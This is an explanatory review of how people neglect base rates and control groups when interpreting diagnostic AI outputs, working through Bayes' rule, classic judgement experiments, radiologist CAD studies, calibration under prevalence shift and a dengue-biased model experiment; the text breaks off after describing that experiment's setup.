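# Base-rate and control-group neglect in people who take AI advice

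## What a diagnosis has to take into account

People commit base-rate neglect when they give too little weight to how common a condition is (its base rate, prevalence or prior probability) in deciding whether a particular person has it. Control-group neglect is a similar error about causes and treatments, such as judging a drug by the patients who took it and giving too little weight to what happened to comparable patients who did not. Psychologists have studied both errors for about fifty years, mostly with evidence from laboratory tests, written descriptions and tallies of cases.

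Increasingly, the evidence comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a program that reads heart tracings or scans, a tool that calculates a risk, or a chatbot that someone asks about a rash. Whether people make the old errors with AI advice is an empirical question. It is harder to answer than it looks because people may also show automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves relative to other information. A patient who believes a false alarm may have overlooked the base rate, overrated the machine, or both, and the resulting belief can be exactly the same. To distinguish these errors, one first has to know what a correct judgement would have taken into account.

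### One flag, counted out in 10,000 people

Suppose an AI examines people for a disease that 1% of them have. It flags 90% of the people who have the disease. This is its sensitivity, or hit rate, which machine-learning engineers call "recall". It also flags 9% of the people who don't have the disease, which is its false-positive rate. Medical papers usually report the specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate, or 91% here. If the AI flags a patient, how likely is it that the patient has the disease?

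Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease, and the AI flags 90 of them. It also flags 9% of the 9,900 people who don't have the disease, which is 891 people.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 90 | 891 | 981 |
| AI does not flag | 10 | 9,009 | 9,019 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

So 981 people get a flag, and 90 of them, about 9%, are ill. This share is the positive predictive value. (The false-positive rate is also 9%, by coincidence.) *Diagnostic tests performance indices* points out that clinicians mostly want the predictive value. Sensitivity is the reverse, the chance that someone known to be ill tests positive.

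The AI in this example is fairly good. It classifies 91% of the 10,000 people correctly, though a program that never flagged anybody would get 99% right, which is a reason to distrust accuracy as a headline figure for rare diseases. A person it flags is nine times as likely to have the disease as the average person in the group, and a person it does not flag has a risk of only about 0.1%. But healthy people outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so the AI flags more healthy people than ill ones, even though it flags only a small share of the healthy and nearly all of the ill.

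How often an algorithm's flags are right depends on how common the condition is among the people tested. *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that looks for a disposition to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms recorded while the heart is beating normally. Its sensitivity is 79% and its specificity is 79.5%. In the original study, 8.4% of patients had the arrhythmia, so about 26% of the algorithm's flags would be right. Among 50-year-olds in general, about 0.5% have it, and only 1.9% of the flags would be right. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population, which may not be true. Haverkamp and colleagues warn that an algorithm can perform worse in ordinary care than in a curated study, where the mix of patients and the quality of the recordings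 are different.

Developers often test on data in which the condition is far more common than in the clinic, which makes the problem easy to miss. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (Mike and Hazzan, 2022) gives the example of a classifier tested on 500 photos of cats and 500 of dogs. It labels 505 photos "cat", and 480 of those labels (95%) are right. But that 95% depends on the even split. With the same error rates and one cat in every hundred photos, only about 16% of the "cat" labels would be right.

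How much a low predictive value matters depends on what the user does next. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that, in unselected emergency patients, around 40–50% of AI alerts for bleeding in the brain are false. It still treats this burden as manageable, because an alert mainly brings a radiologist to the scan sooner. The same share of false alerts would be a serious concern if each alert led straight to surgery.

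### The same result as Bayes' rule

Counting works, but it hides which number is doing what. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates them, and it is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Write H for the hypothesis that the patient has the disease, E for the evidence (here the flag), and read the vertical bar as "given":

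$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is the base rate written as odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For an AI's flag, this is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* (Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues) spells out this substitution for machine-learning models in general. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 9%, or 10. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives 10 to 99, or 10 chances in 109, which is the same 9% as before.

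This form is useful because the likelihood ratio describes the AI (at least roughly, given the caveat about new populations), while the prior odds describe the people it examines. At a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, the prior odds are 3 to 7. The same flag raises them to 30 to 7, so about 81% of the patients the AI flags there are ill.

Haverkamp and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb for likelihood ratios, in which above 10 is strong evidence, 5 to 10 moderate, 2 to 5 weak, and below 2 hardly informative. By that standard the electrocardiogram algorithm, at 3.85, supplies weak evidence. But "strong" describes only how far a result moves the odds, and the final odds also depend on the base rate. A rapid Covid test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% has a likelihood ratio of 40. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions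 in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites figures for this test from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. When 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, 2% of positive results are correct, and when 1,000 in 10,000 have it, 82% are.

A moderate likelihood ratio can change a probability a lot when the starting probability is in the middle of the range. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium* reports a pooled positive likelihood ratio of 7.6 for AI tools that look for this parasite. Where 20% of people carry the infection, a positive result raises the probability to about 66%. Where 1% carry it, a positive result raises the probability to about 7%.

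Evidence can also accumulate. If the patient in the first example had a symptom five times more common in people with the disease than in people without it, the odds of disease would be 5 to 99 before the AI's flag and 50 to 99 after it, a probability of about 34%. This calculation only works if the flag adds information beyond the symptom. If the AI had already used the symptom to reach its result, multiplying by both numbers would count part of the evidence twice.

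### What each kind of neglect leaves out

It is useful to sort the errors of judgement people make when they take AI advice by the part of Bayes' rule they violate. *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective* (Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, 2013; first published in 1983) used this kind of sorting to argue that a single label such as "confirmation bias" had come to cover several different things, and that some supposed cases of bias might not be bias at all.

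Base-rate neglect drops the prior odds. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A person may tacitly treat ill and not ill as equally likely at the outset, in which case the odds after the flag are 10 to 1 and the answer comes out at 91%. Or the person may take the sensitivity itself for the answer, a confusion known as the inverse fallacy, and say 90%. With the numbers of the example nobody could tell these two people apart. They come apart if the false-positive rate is much worse, say 45%. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the first person should say 67%. The second still says 90%, having dropped the false-positive rate along with the base rate. (The correct answer is 2%.)

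People who neglect alternatives get the other factor, the likelihood ratio, wrong because they leave out its denominator. In *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie explains that evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it helps to discriminate between two hypotheses, only to the extent that its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Psychologists use the term pseudodiagnosticity for treating evidence as support for one hypothesis without asking how probable it is under the others. For example, a symptom that 90% of patients with a disease have is no evidence for the disease if 90% of everyone else has it too.

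People without the disease are a mixed group, and a single false-positive rate averages over them. Suppose that 900 of the 9,900 people without the disease have a harmless condition that looks much like it, and that the AI flags 55% of them (495 people) and 4.4% of the remaining 9,000, who are healthy (396 people). The total is still 891 and the false-positive rate is still 9%. But now about half of the 981 flagged people have the harmless condition, which makes it by far the most likely diagnosis. The flag's likelihood ratio for the disease is about 20 when the alternative is being healthy, but only 1.6 when the alternative is the harmless condition. A user could therefore know the base rate of the disease, apply the AI's published error rates correctly, and arrive at a 9% chance of disease without ever considering the harmless condition.

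When the question is whether a treatment works, control-group data play the part that the false-positive rate plays in diagnosis. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had physicians treat fictitious patients with an invented drug. With the drug 70% recovered, and without it 20% did, so they count its effectiveness as the difference, 50 percentage points. About 20 in every 100 treated patients would have got better anyway. If 70% of untreated patients had recovered too, the drug would have done nothing, and a doctor who watched only the treated ones would have seen exactly the same run of successes. (Some writers call the recovery rate without treatment a "base rate" as well. Here the term is reserved for how common a condition is.)

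The two kinds of neglect can also reinforce each other. Suppose a clinic gives a worthless drug to all 981 people whom the AI flagged, and examines them a year later. At least 891 of them, or 91%, will be free of the disease, because they never had it. Anyone who took the flags for diagnoses will think the drug is superb. A comparison group of flagged but untreated people would do just as well, which would show both that the drug doesn't work and that most of the flags were false alarms.

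### The forms that AI advice takes

How much of this reasoning the user has to do depends on what the AI provides. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes several kinds of output that such software gives health professionals: lists of options, sometimes in order of priority; single recommendations; estimates of risk; differential diagnoses (the candidate diseases that could explain a patient's findings); and assignments of patients to a course of care.

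The simplest form of AI diagnosis is a verdict, a category such as "positive" or a named disease with no probability attached. The user still has to calculate the probability, which requires the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Many classifiers compute a score internally but report only "positive" when it is above some cut-off, so the user can't tell a borderline case from an obvious one. Haverkamp and colleagues suggest setting the cut-off higher in a general practice, where few patients have the arrhythmia, than in a specialist centre.

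If the AI gives a probability ("9% risk"), the user may not need to do any arithmetic. This works only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that about 9 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives 9% turn out to be ill, and if the patient comes from a population like the one in which its calibration was checked. A model can be excellent at ranking ill people above healthy ones and still give probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. If the 9% already reflects the base rate, a careful user who adjusts for the base rate again will make the estimate less accurate.

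Some tools sort patients into classes to guide treatment. One of the FDA's examples assigns people with chronic low back pain either to conservative management or to a spine surgeon. Vinas and colleagues showed physicians AI labels that classed patients as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a drug. Checking such labels requires four recovery rates, with and without treatment in each class. Suppose 80% of "high responders" recover with the drug and 60% without it, while 50% of "low responders" recover with it and 10% without it. The drug helps the low responders twice as much, raising their recovery rate by 40 percentage points rather than 20, but a comparison of treated patients alone would seem to support the labels.

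A chatbot may also name a disease and give its reasons. The closest item in the FDA's inventory is software that offers a differential diagnosis, which may narrow to a single disease when the alternatives "are highly improbable". A chatbot may name one disease without any assurance that the alternatives are improbable, and its answer seldom comes with a sensitivity or a false-positive rate for the kind of question the user asked. Suppose it suggests an overactive thyroid because the user reports weight loss, a racing pulse and trembling hands. These reasons only repeat the symptoms the user reported, so they add no new evidence. They also concern only how well the symptoms fit thyroid disease. Anxiety can also cause a racing pulse and trembling hands, and unless the chatbot mentions it, the user has to think of it, and then work out how common each condition is and how well each explains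 the weight loss.

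## Base-rate neglect when a machine gives the verdict

The best-known evidence for base-rate neglect comes from a few short problems that psychologists and physicians wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. The problems don't involve AI, but experiments on machine advice have reused their format and sometimes their numbers, so they are the natural baseline.

### The original problems

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that the mix was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was conservative and careful, had no interest in politics, and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

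Scoring the answers doesn't require knowing how diagnostic Jack's hobbies are, because each description has the same likelihood ratio in both groups, and the ratio cancels when we compare them. The prior odds of "engineer" are 7 to 3 in one group and 3 to 7 in the other, so the final odds should be 5.44 times as high in the first group for every description. If people in the low-engineer group give a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, people in the high-engineer group should give him about 84%. The average answers were 50% in the low-engineer group and 55% in the high-engineer group.

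Kahneman and Tversky wrote one description, of a man called Dick, to fit both professions equally well. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, though the correct answers were 30% and 70%. People given no description did answer 30% and 70%, so they understood the base rate and could use it, but they stopped using it when given a worthless description.

People also neglected base rates that they knew from their own experience. In another experiment in the paper, 114 psychology graduate students read a personality sketch of a student, Tom W., and ranked the subjects he might be studying. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although another group had estimated that about three times as many students were in humanities and education. The graduate students relied on the sketch even though they had a low opinion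 of the kind of personality test behind it.

The taxicab problem is closer to AI advice, because a witness with a known error rate gives a verdict. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (1981), 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. After a hit-and-run accident at night, a witness identifies the cab as Blue, and a court finds that the witness gets each colour right 80% of the time. Multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 12 to 17, or a 41% chance that the cab was Blue. The typical answer was 80%.

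In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked a similar question of 20 fourth-year students, 20 house officers and 20 attending physicians at Harvard Medical School. A disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms? The answer is about 2%, assuming the test catches every case, which the question did not specify. According to *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts*, 27 of the 60 said 95% and only 11 said 2%. In a later repeat, described in Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, six of 25 attending physicians got it right, and 95% was again the most common answer.

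Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, looked at how physicians use mammograms in deciding whether a woman with a breast mass needs a biopsy. Later authors often turn this into a problem about routine screening. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives a version in which 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman with a positive mammogram then has a 7.8% chance of cancer. Eddy's survey of physicians was informal. A UC San Diego lecture slide gives the usually quoted result that 95 out of 100 American doctors guessed around 75%. The slide also includes 24 German doctors' answers to a version with a prevalence of 0.8%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 7%.

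In all these problems, most wrong answers are too high, but they could come from different mistakes. The table shows the answers people would give if they started from even odds, and the answers they would give if they committed the inverse fallacy.

| Problem | Correct answer | Starting from even odds | Taking the hit rate as the answer | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxicab | 41% | 80% | 80% | Typically 80% |
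| Harvard question | 2% | 95% | 100% | Most often 95% |
| Mammogram, American doctors | 7.8% | 89% | 80% | Around 75% |
| Mammogram, German doctors | 9% | 93% | 90% | A third said 10% or less, a third 50–80%, a third 90% |

The taxicab problem cannot separate the two mistakes, because the witness is equally accurate for both colours. The usual Harvard answer of 95% is consistent with starting from even odds, but someone who subtracted the 5% false-positive rate from 100% would also reach it. The mammogram answers look more like the inverse fallacy, and *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites research in which clinicians often confused the predictive value with the sensitivity. Stating the prevalence more prominently might help people who forgot it, but it would do little for a doctor who reads "90% sensitive" as "90% likely to be ill".

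### When people do use base rates

Some of the best evidence that people can use base rates comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, which changed one line of the taxicab problem. The two companies were now the same size, but Green cabs had 85% of the accidents. The correct answer was still 41%, and the typical answer fell from 80% to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause (perhaps Green's drivers are reckless) and ignore it when it is only a count. People also used the base rate when the evidence about the particular cab was vague. When Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, and intercoms were more common in one company's cabs, the median answer was 48%.

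If this is right, AI diagnosis is close to the worst case for base-rate neglect. Users usually see the prevalence of a disease as a headcount, if they see it at all, while the AI gives them a very specific verdict on this patient's scan.

Jonathan Koehler made the general criticism in the 1990s, arguing that people often use base rates and that the useful question is when and how much. Part of this dispute is about the word "neglect", which Tversky and Kahneman used for gross underweighting as well as for ignoring the base rate entirely. Even the five-point difference in the engineer-lawyer problem was statistically significant. The evidence in their own review is also mixed. When the descriptions favoured neither profession, one later experiment found that people relied on the base rate alone, and most found something between that and ignoring it.

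A different objection concerns the format of the numbers. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that nobody can tell whether the mind has a procedure for Bayesian inference without specifying what kind of input it takes. They recommended natural frequencies, counts that preserve the base rate. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer restates Eddy's problem with such counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the women without cancer also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, and the user cannot forget the base rate because the 8 and the 95 already include it.

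Physicians did much better with frequencies than with probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 8% of them came close to the right answer on the mammography problem when they had probabilities and 46% when they had frequencies, so more than half still got it wrong in the easier format. Frequencies helped in all four of the diagnostic tasks. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) extended the claim to harder problems.

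### Radiologists and a computer's verdict

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which looks for signs of disease in medical images, has been used clinically for breast cancer since 1998. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, recruited 28 radiologists at two annual meetings of their professional society. Each radiologist was shown the base rate of breast cancer in a group of patients, the hit rate and false-alarm rate of a hypothetical CAD system, and the system's verdict on one mammogram, but not the mammogram itself. The radiologist then used a slider to estimate the percentage chance of cancer. Each did this 20 times with different numbers.

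The base rate was 0.5% or 5%, the hit rate was 95% or 100%, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 5% to 95%. With these numbers, the correct chance of cancer is never much above 50% and is usually below 10%. The radiologists overestimated it by 30 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

Branch and colleagues report two results that are hard to reconcile about whether the radiologists neglected the base rate. When they regressed the radiologists' estimates on the four pieces of information, the base rate had no significant effect, which is what neglect predicts. But they also compared a model that included the base rate with one that left it out, found a significant difference, and concluded that base-rate neglect did not fully account for the errors. They do not show the data for this comparison. If leaving out the base rate makes a difference to the model, the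 radiologists presumably used it at least a little.

A simpler result in the same paper shows that the conclusion is right anyway. The verdict was negative on half of the trials. If the hit rate is 100%, the system never misses a cancer, so a negative verdict rules cancer out whatever the base rate is. The radiologists still gave probabilities above zero. Someone who neglected only the base rate would not make this mistake, nor would someone who confused the chance of a negative verdict given cancer (here zero) with the chance of cancer given a negative verdict. Maybe the radiologists did not believe that a CAD system could never miss a cancer, or maybe they left the slider near the middle when they were unsure. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

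So the radiologists underweighted the base rate, and something else also pushed their estimates up. The evidence for the underweighting is decent but not overwhelming. Under Bayes' rule, the estimates after a positive verdict should have averaged about 3% at the lower base rate and 18% at the higher one, and a 15-point gap is not easy to detect in such scattered answers from 28 people. On the other hand, the base rate changed from trial to trial, and Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people give a base rate more weight when they see it vary than when they see only one value.

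Branch and colleagues think the radiologists also gave the verdict too much weight, and neglected the false-alarm rate when the verdict was negative. The second is hardly an error. With a hit rate of 100%, the false-alarm rate doesn't affect the correct answer after a negative verdict. With a hit rate of 95% and the higher base rate, it moves the correct answer only between about 0.3% and 5%.

The paper's equation 1b, which covers negative verdicts, is also wrong. It divides by the probability of a positive verdict instead of a negative one, which on some trials would give a "probability" of about 1,700%. This looks like a misprint, and the main results do not seem to depend on it. The errors that Branch and colleagues report range from −42 to +100 points, which the printed formula could not produce, and they correctly give zero as the answer for a negative verdict from a system that never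 misses.

In a second experiment, 25 laypeople did the same task and overestimated by 37 points. Their answers varied significantly with the base rate, unlike the radiologists', but were further off overall. In separate blocks of trials, the laypeople also decided whether to recall the patient for further testing. They recalled 83% of patients after a positive verdict and 38% after a negative one. Caution about cancer could explain high recall rates, but it does not explain why they often recalled patients whose chance of cancer was zero.

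Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, tested whether the errors were specific to cancer. They gave laypeople the same kind of problem in four scenarios. One was again about CAD and mammograms, one was about a breathalyser and drunk drivers, and two were about a military drone looking for enemy snipers. The first three scenarios used the same numbers and had 12 or 13 participants each. In each of these, people overestimated by 33 points on average. Fear of missing a cancer is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

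Their main result is that no single factor explains people's estimates. Together, the factors explained about 30 to 45% of the variance, depending on the scenario, and no factor accounted for more than 53% of the explained variance. In the mammogram scenario, the machine's verdict accounted for 48% of the explained variance and the base rate for 2%. This is a good argument that base-rate neglect is not the only cause of the errors. Neglect could still be an important cause, though, because if people neglect the base rate, it will explain very little of the variation in their answers.

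Branch and Hegdé also report that no factor contributed significantly more than its "fair share". By this they mean an equal share, but Bayes' rule does not weight the factors equally. After a negative verdict from a system that never misses, for instance, the other numbers should have no weight. Branch and Hegdé also give inconsistent figures for the effect of the base rate in the mammogram scenario, a t value of −3.39 and a p value of 0.69. A t value of −0.39 would fit that p value, and they treat the effect as insignificant in the text.

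Many people who study machine learning also neglect the base rate. Mike and Hazzan rewrote the Harvard question for 98 people taking introductory courses in the subject. In their version, an algorithm detects every photo of a lion but also labels 5% of photos of other animals as lions, and one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. They asked for the probability that a photo labeled as a lion shows one. Given seven options, 39% of participants chose the right answer, about 2%, and 32% chose 95%. The success rate was about twice that at Harvard, but multiple choice makes the question easier. More than half of those who answered correctly explained their answer with Bayes' rule. Of the 26 high-school computer science teachers in the sample, 5 answered correctly.

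None of these experiments included a comparison group that saw the same numbers attributed to a human witness or a laboratory test. They show that people mishandle a machine's verdict in much the same way as other evidence, but they can't show whether people make larger errors when the verdict comes from a machine.

### Whether the errors matter in a clinic

A standard objection to these problems is that doctors do not test people at random. Someone who gets a test usually has symptoms or a risk factor, so the base rate is higher and neglecting it leads to a smaller error. In the Harvard question, a doctor who answers 95% is wrong by 93 percentage points. If 30% of the people who take the same test have the disease, the correct answer is about 90%, and the doctor is wrong by only 5 points.

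This objection is weaker for screening, where CAD has been used most. Branch and colleagues note that by 2016, over 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system. Base rates in screening really are low. *A universal translator for AI scores* analyses the output of an open-source AI on 130,712 screening mammograms, 907 (0.7%) of which were positive for cancer. Even at the highest scores, about 61% of the AI's positive results were false.

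In another respect, the laboratory problems are easier than practice, because they give people the base rate, while a doctor in a clinic has to supply it. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* describes a survey of 414 physicians who read about a case and estimated the probability of breast cancer before any test. Their median estimate was 10%, while the figure from the scientific evidence was 0.2%. Suppose an AI's flag has a likelihood ratio of 10. Starting from 0.2%, the probability after the flag is about 2%, but a doctor who starts from 10% and applies Bayes' rule perfectly will arrive at 53%. The doctor has the wrong base rate but gives it full weight, so this isn't base-rate neglect, and a lesson in Bayes' rule would not help.

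It is also unclear how much the estimates affect decisions. In AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, Larson criticizes a different study of clinicians, suggesting that they might overestimate the probability of disease and then recalibrate when they decide on further tests or treatment. Branch and colleagues have some evidence against this, since the laypeople's recall decisions tracked their probability estimates. But the radiologists did not make recall decisions, and radiologists at work also have the image, the patient's history and some experience of how often the software is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is a little closer to ordinary use because it compares people's decisions about a common and a rare disease without asking them to calculate a probability.

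### Showing the predictive value

Natural frequencies are the remedy with the most evidence behind them. Branch and colleagues presented each rate both as a fraction and as what they call a natural frequency, such as "5 in 1000", but the radiologists still overestimated.

However, the format they describe differs slightly from the one that helped Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's physicians. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines natural frequencies as counts that preserve base rates, so they have to follow a single group of people. For example, if 5 of 1,000 women have cancer and the system flags all 5, plus about 50 of the 995 who don't have cancer, a user can see that 5 of the roughly 55 flagged women have cancer. If the screen instead shows "5 in 1000" for the base rate and a separate "50 in 1000" for the false-alarm rate, the user still has to work out how to combine them.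 The result is therefore evidence against writing each rate as a frequency, but only weak evidence against natural frequencies.

Mike and Hazzan's test of frequencies has the same weakness. In the second phase of their study, 153 people answered the lion question and an equivalent one about diseased tomato bushes. In the tomato question, the algorithm wrongly flags "5 out of 100 healthy bushes" and the disease affects "about 1 out of 1,000 bushes", so the counts have different denominators. 58% answered the tomato question correctly and 50% the lion question, and the difference was not significant in any of the three groups of participants. Mike and Hazzan suggest that the tomato question helped people with the lion question, because only 39% had got the lion question right in the first phase. They may be right, but different people took part in the two phases.

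An AI tool can display proper natural frequencies only if it has a base rate for the people it is examining. With that base rate, it could calculate and display the predictive value itself. Branch and colleagues similarly suggest that CAD systems could provide the expected probability of cancer for each mammogram.

A general accuracy figure may not be a good substitute. Kahneman and Tversky told some people that predictions from short personality sketches were right about 55% of the time, and others that they were right about 27% of the time. The second group was less confident in its predictions, as it should have been, but those predictions were no closer to the base rates. Someone who hears that an AI is often wrong might similarly trust it less without thinking about how rare the disease is.

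*A universal translator for AI scores* proposes showing two error rates next to each score. The false discovery rate is the share of positive results that are wrong, or one minus the positive predictive value. The false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong. Both already account for the base rate, but only that of the population in which they were measured. In the mammography data, the false discovery rate falls from 99% at the low end of the scores to 61% at the high end, while the false omission rate rises from 0.03% to 0.65%. The paper includes no test of whether these numbers improve people's judgement.

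Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues on how laypeople react to an AI's error rates. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits, including one against a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 56.3% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI. When an AI had found the bleed, 72.9% did, but this fell to 48.8% among those who also learned the AI's false discovery rate. When the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% sided with the patient, or 34% if they knew that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong.

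These are big effects, so people clearly don't ignore a false discovery rate when they see one. It is harder to say whether they use it correctly, because the participants were judging blame, which has no Bayesian answer, and they knew that this patient had a bleed. To test this, an experiment on diagnosis would have to show people the predictive value before they knew the outcome and compare their estimates with it.

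*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested another option, giving people a probability for the individual case, on reasoning tasks outside medicine. Participants recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw predicted probabilities, compared with 16.2% when they saw an explanation from a language model. With probabilities, they also agreed with the AI less often when it was right (75.8% against 84.2%). Neither measure differed significantly across the four conditions, although recovery came close (p = 0.055). The probabilities also did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI's prediction alone.

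## Whether the AI's answer already includes the base rate

Whether it is an error to ignore the base rate depends on what the AI's output contains. A user who is given only a verdict makes a mistake by ignoring how common the disease is, but a figure such as "9% risk" may already take the prevalence into account. Users often have no way to find out whether it does.

### Counting the base rate twice

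A calibrated probability from a model fitted to the same population already includes the base rate, but a verdict with a published sensitivity and false-positive rate does not, so the user has to add it. If the AI's screen for the disease that 1% of people have shows "9%" instead of "positive", the user should believe that number. But a user who has just learned about rare diseases and false alarms might treat the 9% as raw evidence and discount it for the low prevalence. In odds, that means multiplying 10 to 99 by the base rate of 1 to 99 a second time, which gives 10 to 9,801, or about 0.1%. A patient whom the AI did not flag also has a risk of about 0.1%, so the second correction cancels the AI's finding.

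Users should still adjust a calibrated probability for facts the model did not have. Suppose a symptom checker that is well calibrated for feverish patients in a European city gives one of them a 1% chance of dengue, a mosquito-borne tropical infection. The patient has just returned from a region with an outbreak, and the odds of dengue are 20 times as high among such travellers. This raises the patient's odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%, assuming the model's inputs did not already include travel history.

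### A probability with the wrong base rate in it

Developers often train a model on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, because a model that gets very few examples of a disease may learn little about it. The model's probabilities then assume that half of all patients are ill. To use them elsewhere, one has to take out the old prior odds and put in the new ones:

$$\text{correct odds} = \text{reported odds} \times \frac{\text{prior odds where the model is used}}{\text{prior odds in the training data}}$$

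Suppose such a model reports a 90% chance of illness, which is odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1, so the whole factor of 9 comes from the patient's data. In a population where 1% are ill, the correct odds are 9 times 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the patient has about an 8% chance of being ill. The table gives the correct probability when a model reports 90%, for different combinations of training and use.

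| Ill in the training data | Used where 1% are ill | Used where 10% are ill | Used where 50% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 45% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 8% | 50% | 90% |

The error can be an overestimate or an underestimate. A model trained on data from a screening programme will understate the risk of patients at a specialist clinic. Verdicts have the same problem if they come from a cut-off on the probability. If the balanced model labels everyone above 50% "positive", in the population where 1% are ill it will flag people whose chance of disease is barely above 1%.

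In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured how changes in prevalence affect a model's probabilities. They trained neural networks on 30 public medical image tasks, from X-rays to colonoscopy, and varied the test images from equal numbers of each class to ten of the most common class for every one of the rarest. The probabilities became less well calibrated as the classes became more unequal. A popular fix, dividing all of a model's raw scores by a single number, did not solve the problem because it can make the model more or less confident but can't shift the probabilities away from a disease that has become rarer. When Godau and colleagues also added a constant to each class's score and reweighted the calibration data by the ratio of new to old prevalence, the calibration error stayed close to zero and wrong classifications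 fell by 25% on average.

This correction needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, so a hospital could make it without labelling any images. Few researchers seem to make it. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, one mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned scores into decisions. The experiments probably understate the problem for screening, because even at a ratio of ten to one, the rarer class makes up 9% of a two-class task.

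Correcting the prior is not enough if the likelihood ratio changes too, for instance because the training cases were severe and the new ones are mild. The correction also requires knowing the prevalence in the training data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes a way to infer it from the model's probabilities, but the estimate gets worse as the model's calibration gets worse. If the model gave a diagnosis a probability of zero, the correction cannot raise it, because it works by multiplying that probability.

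Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested a new class of models that choose among fixed options and assign a probability to each. On examination questions, one model assigned a probability of at least 90% to three quarters of its answers, and 98.5% of those answers were right. The paper still concludes that the probabilities need validation for each task before clinical use. Exam writers decide how often each disease appears, so even perfect calibration on an exam would not guarantee good calibration for patients in a clinic.

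### An AI that had learned from too much dengue

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI with the wrong base rate. They asked 46 laypeople in the UK to use ten nonspecific symptoms to diagnose fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue. The researchers described the base rates in words, calling the common cold the "most prevalent human disease", influenza "common" and dengue "very rare", with six locally acquired cases in Europe. In each of 120 trials, participants chose a disease, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer.

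Sixty of the trials used a model with balanced training data. The other sixty used a model whose training data were about 90% dengue cases, because the researchers had kept only 5% of the colds and influenza cases. Participants did not know about the difference. On test data with equal numbers of each disease, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the dengue-heavy model 73%.

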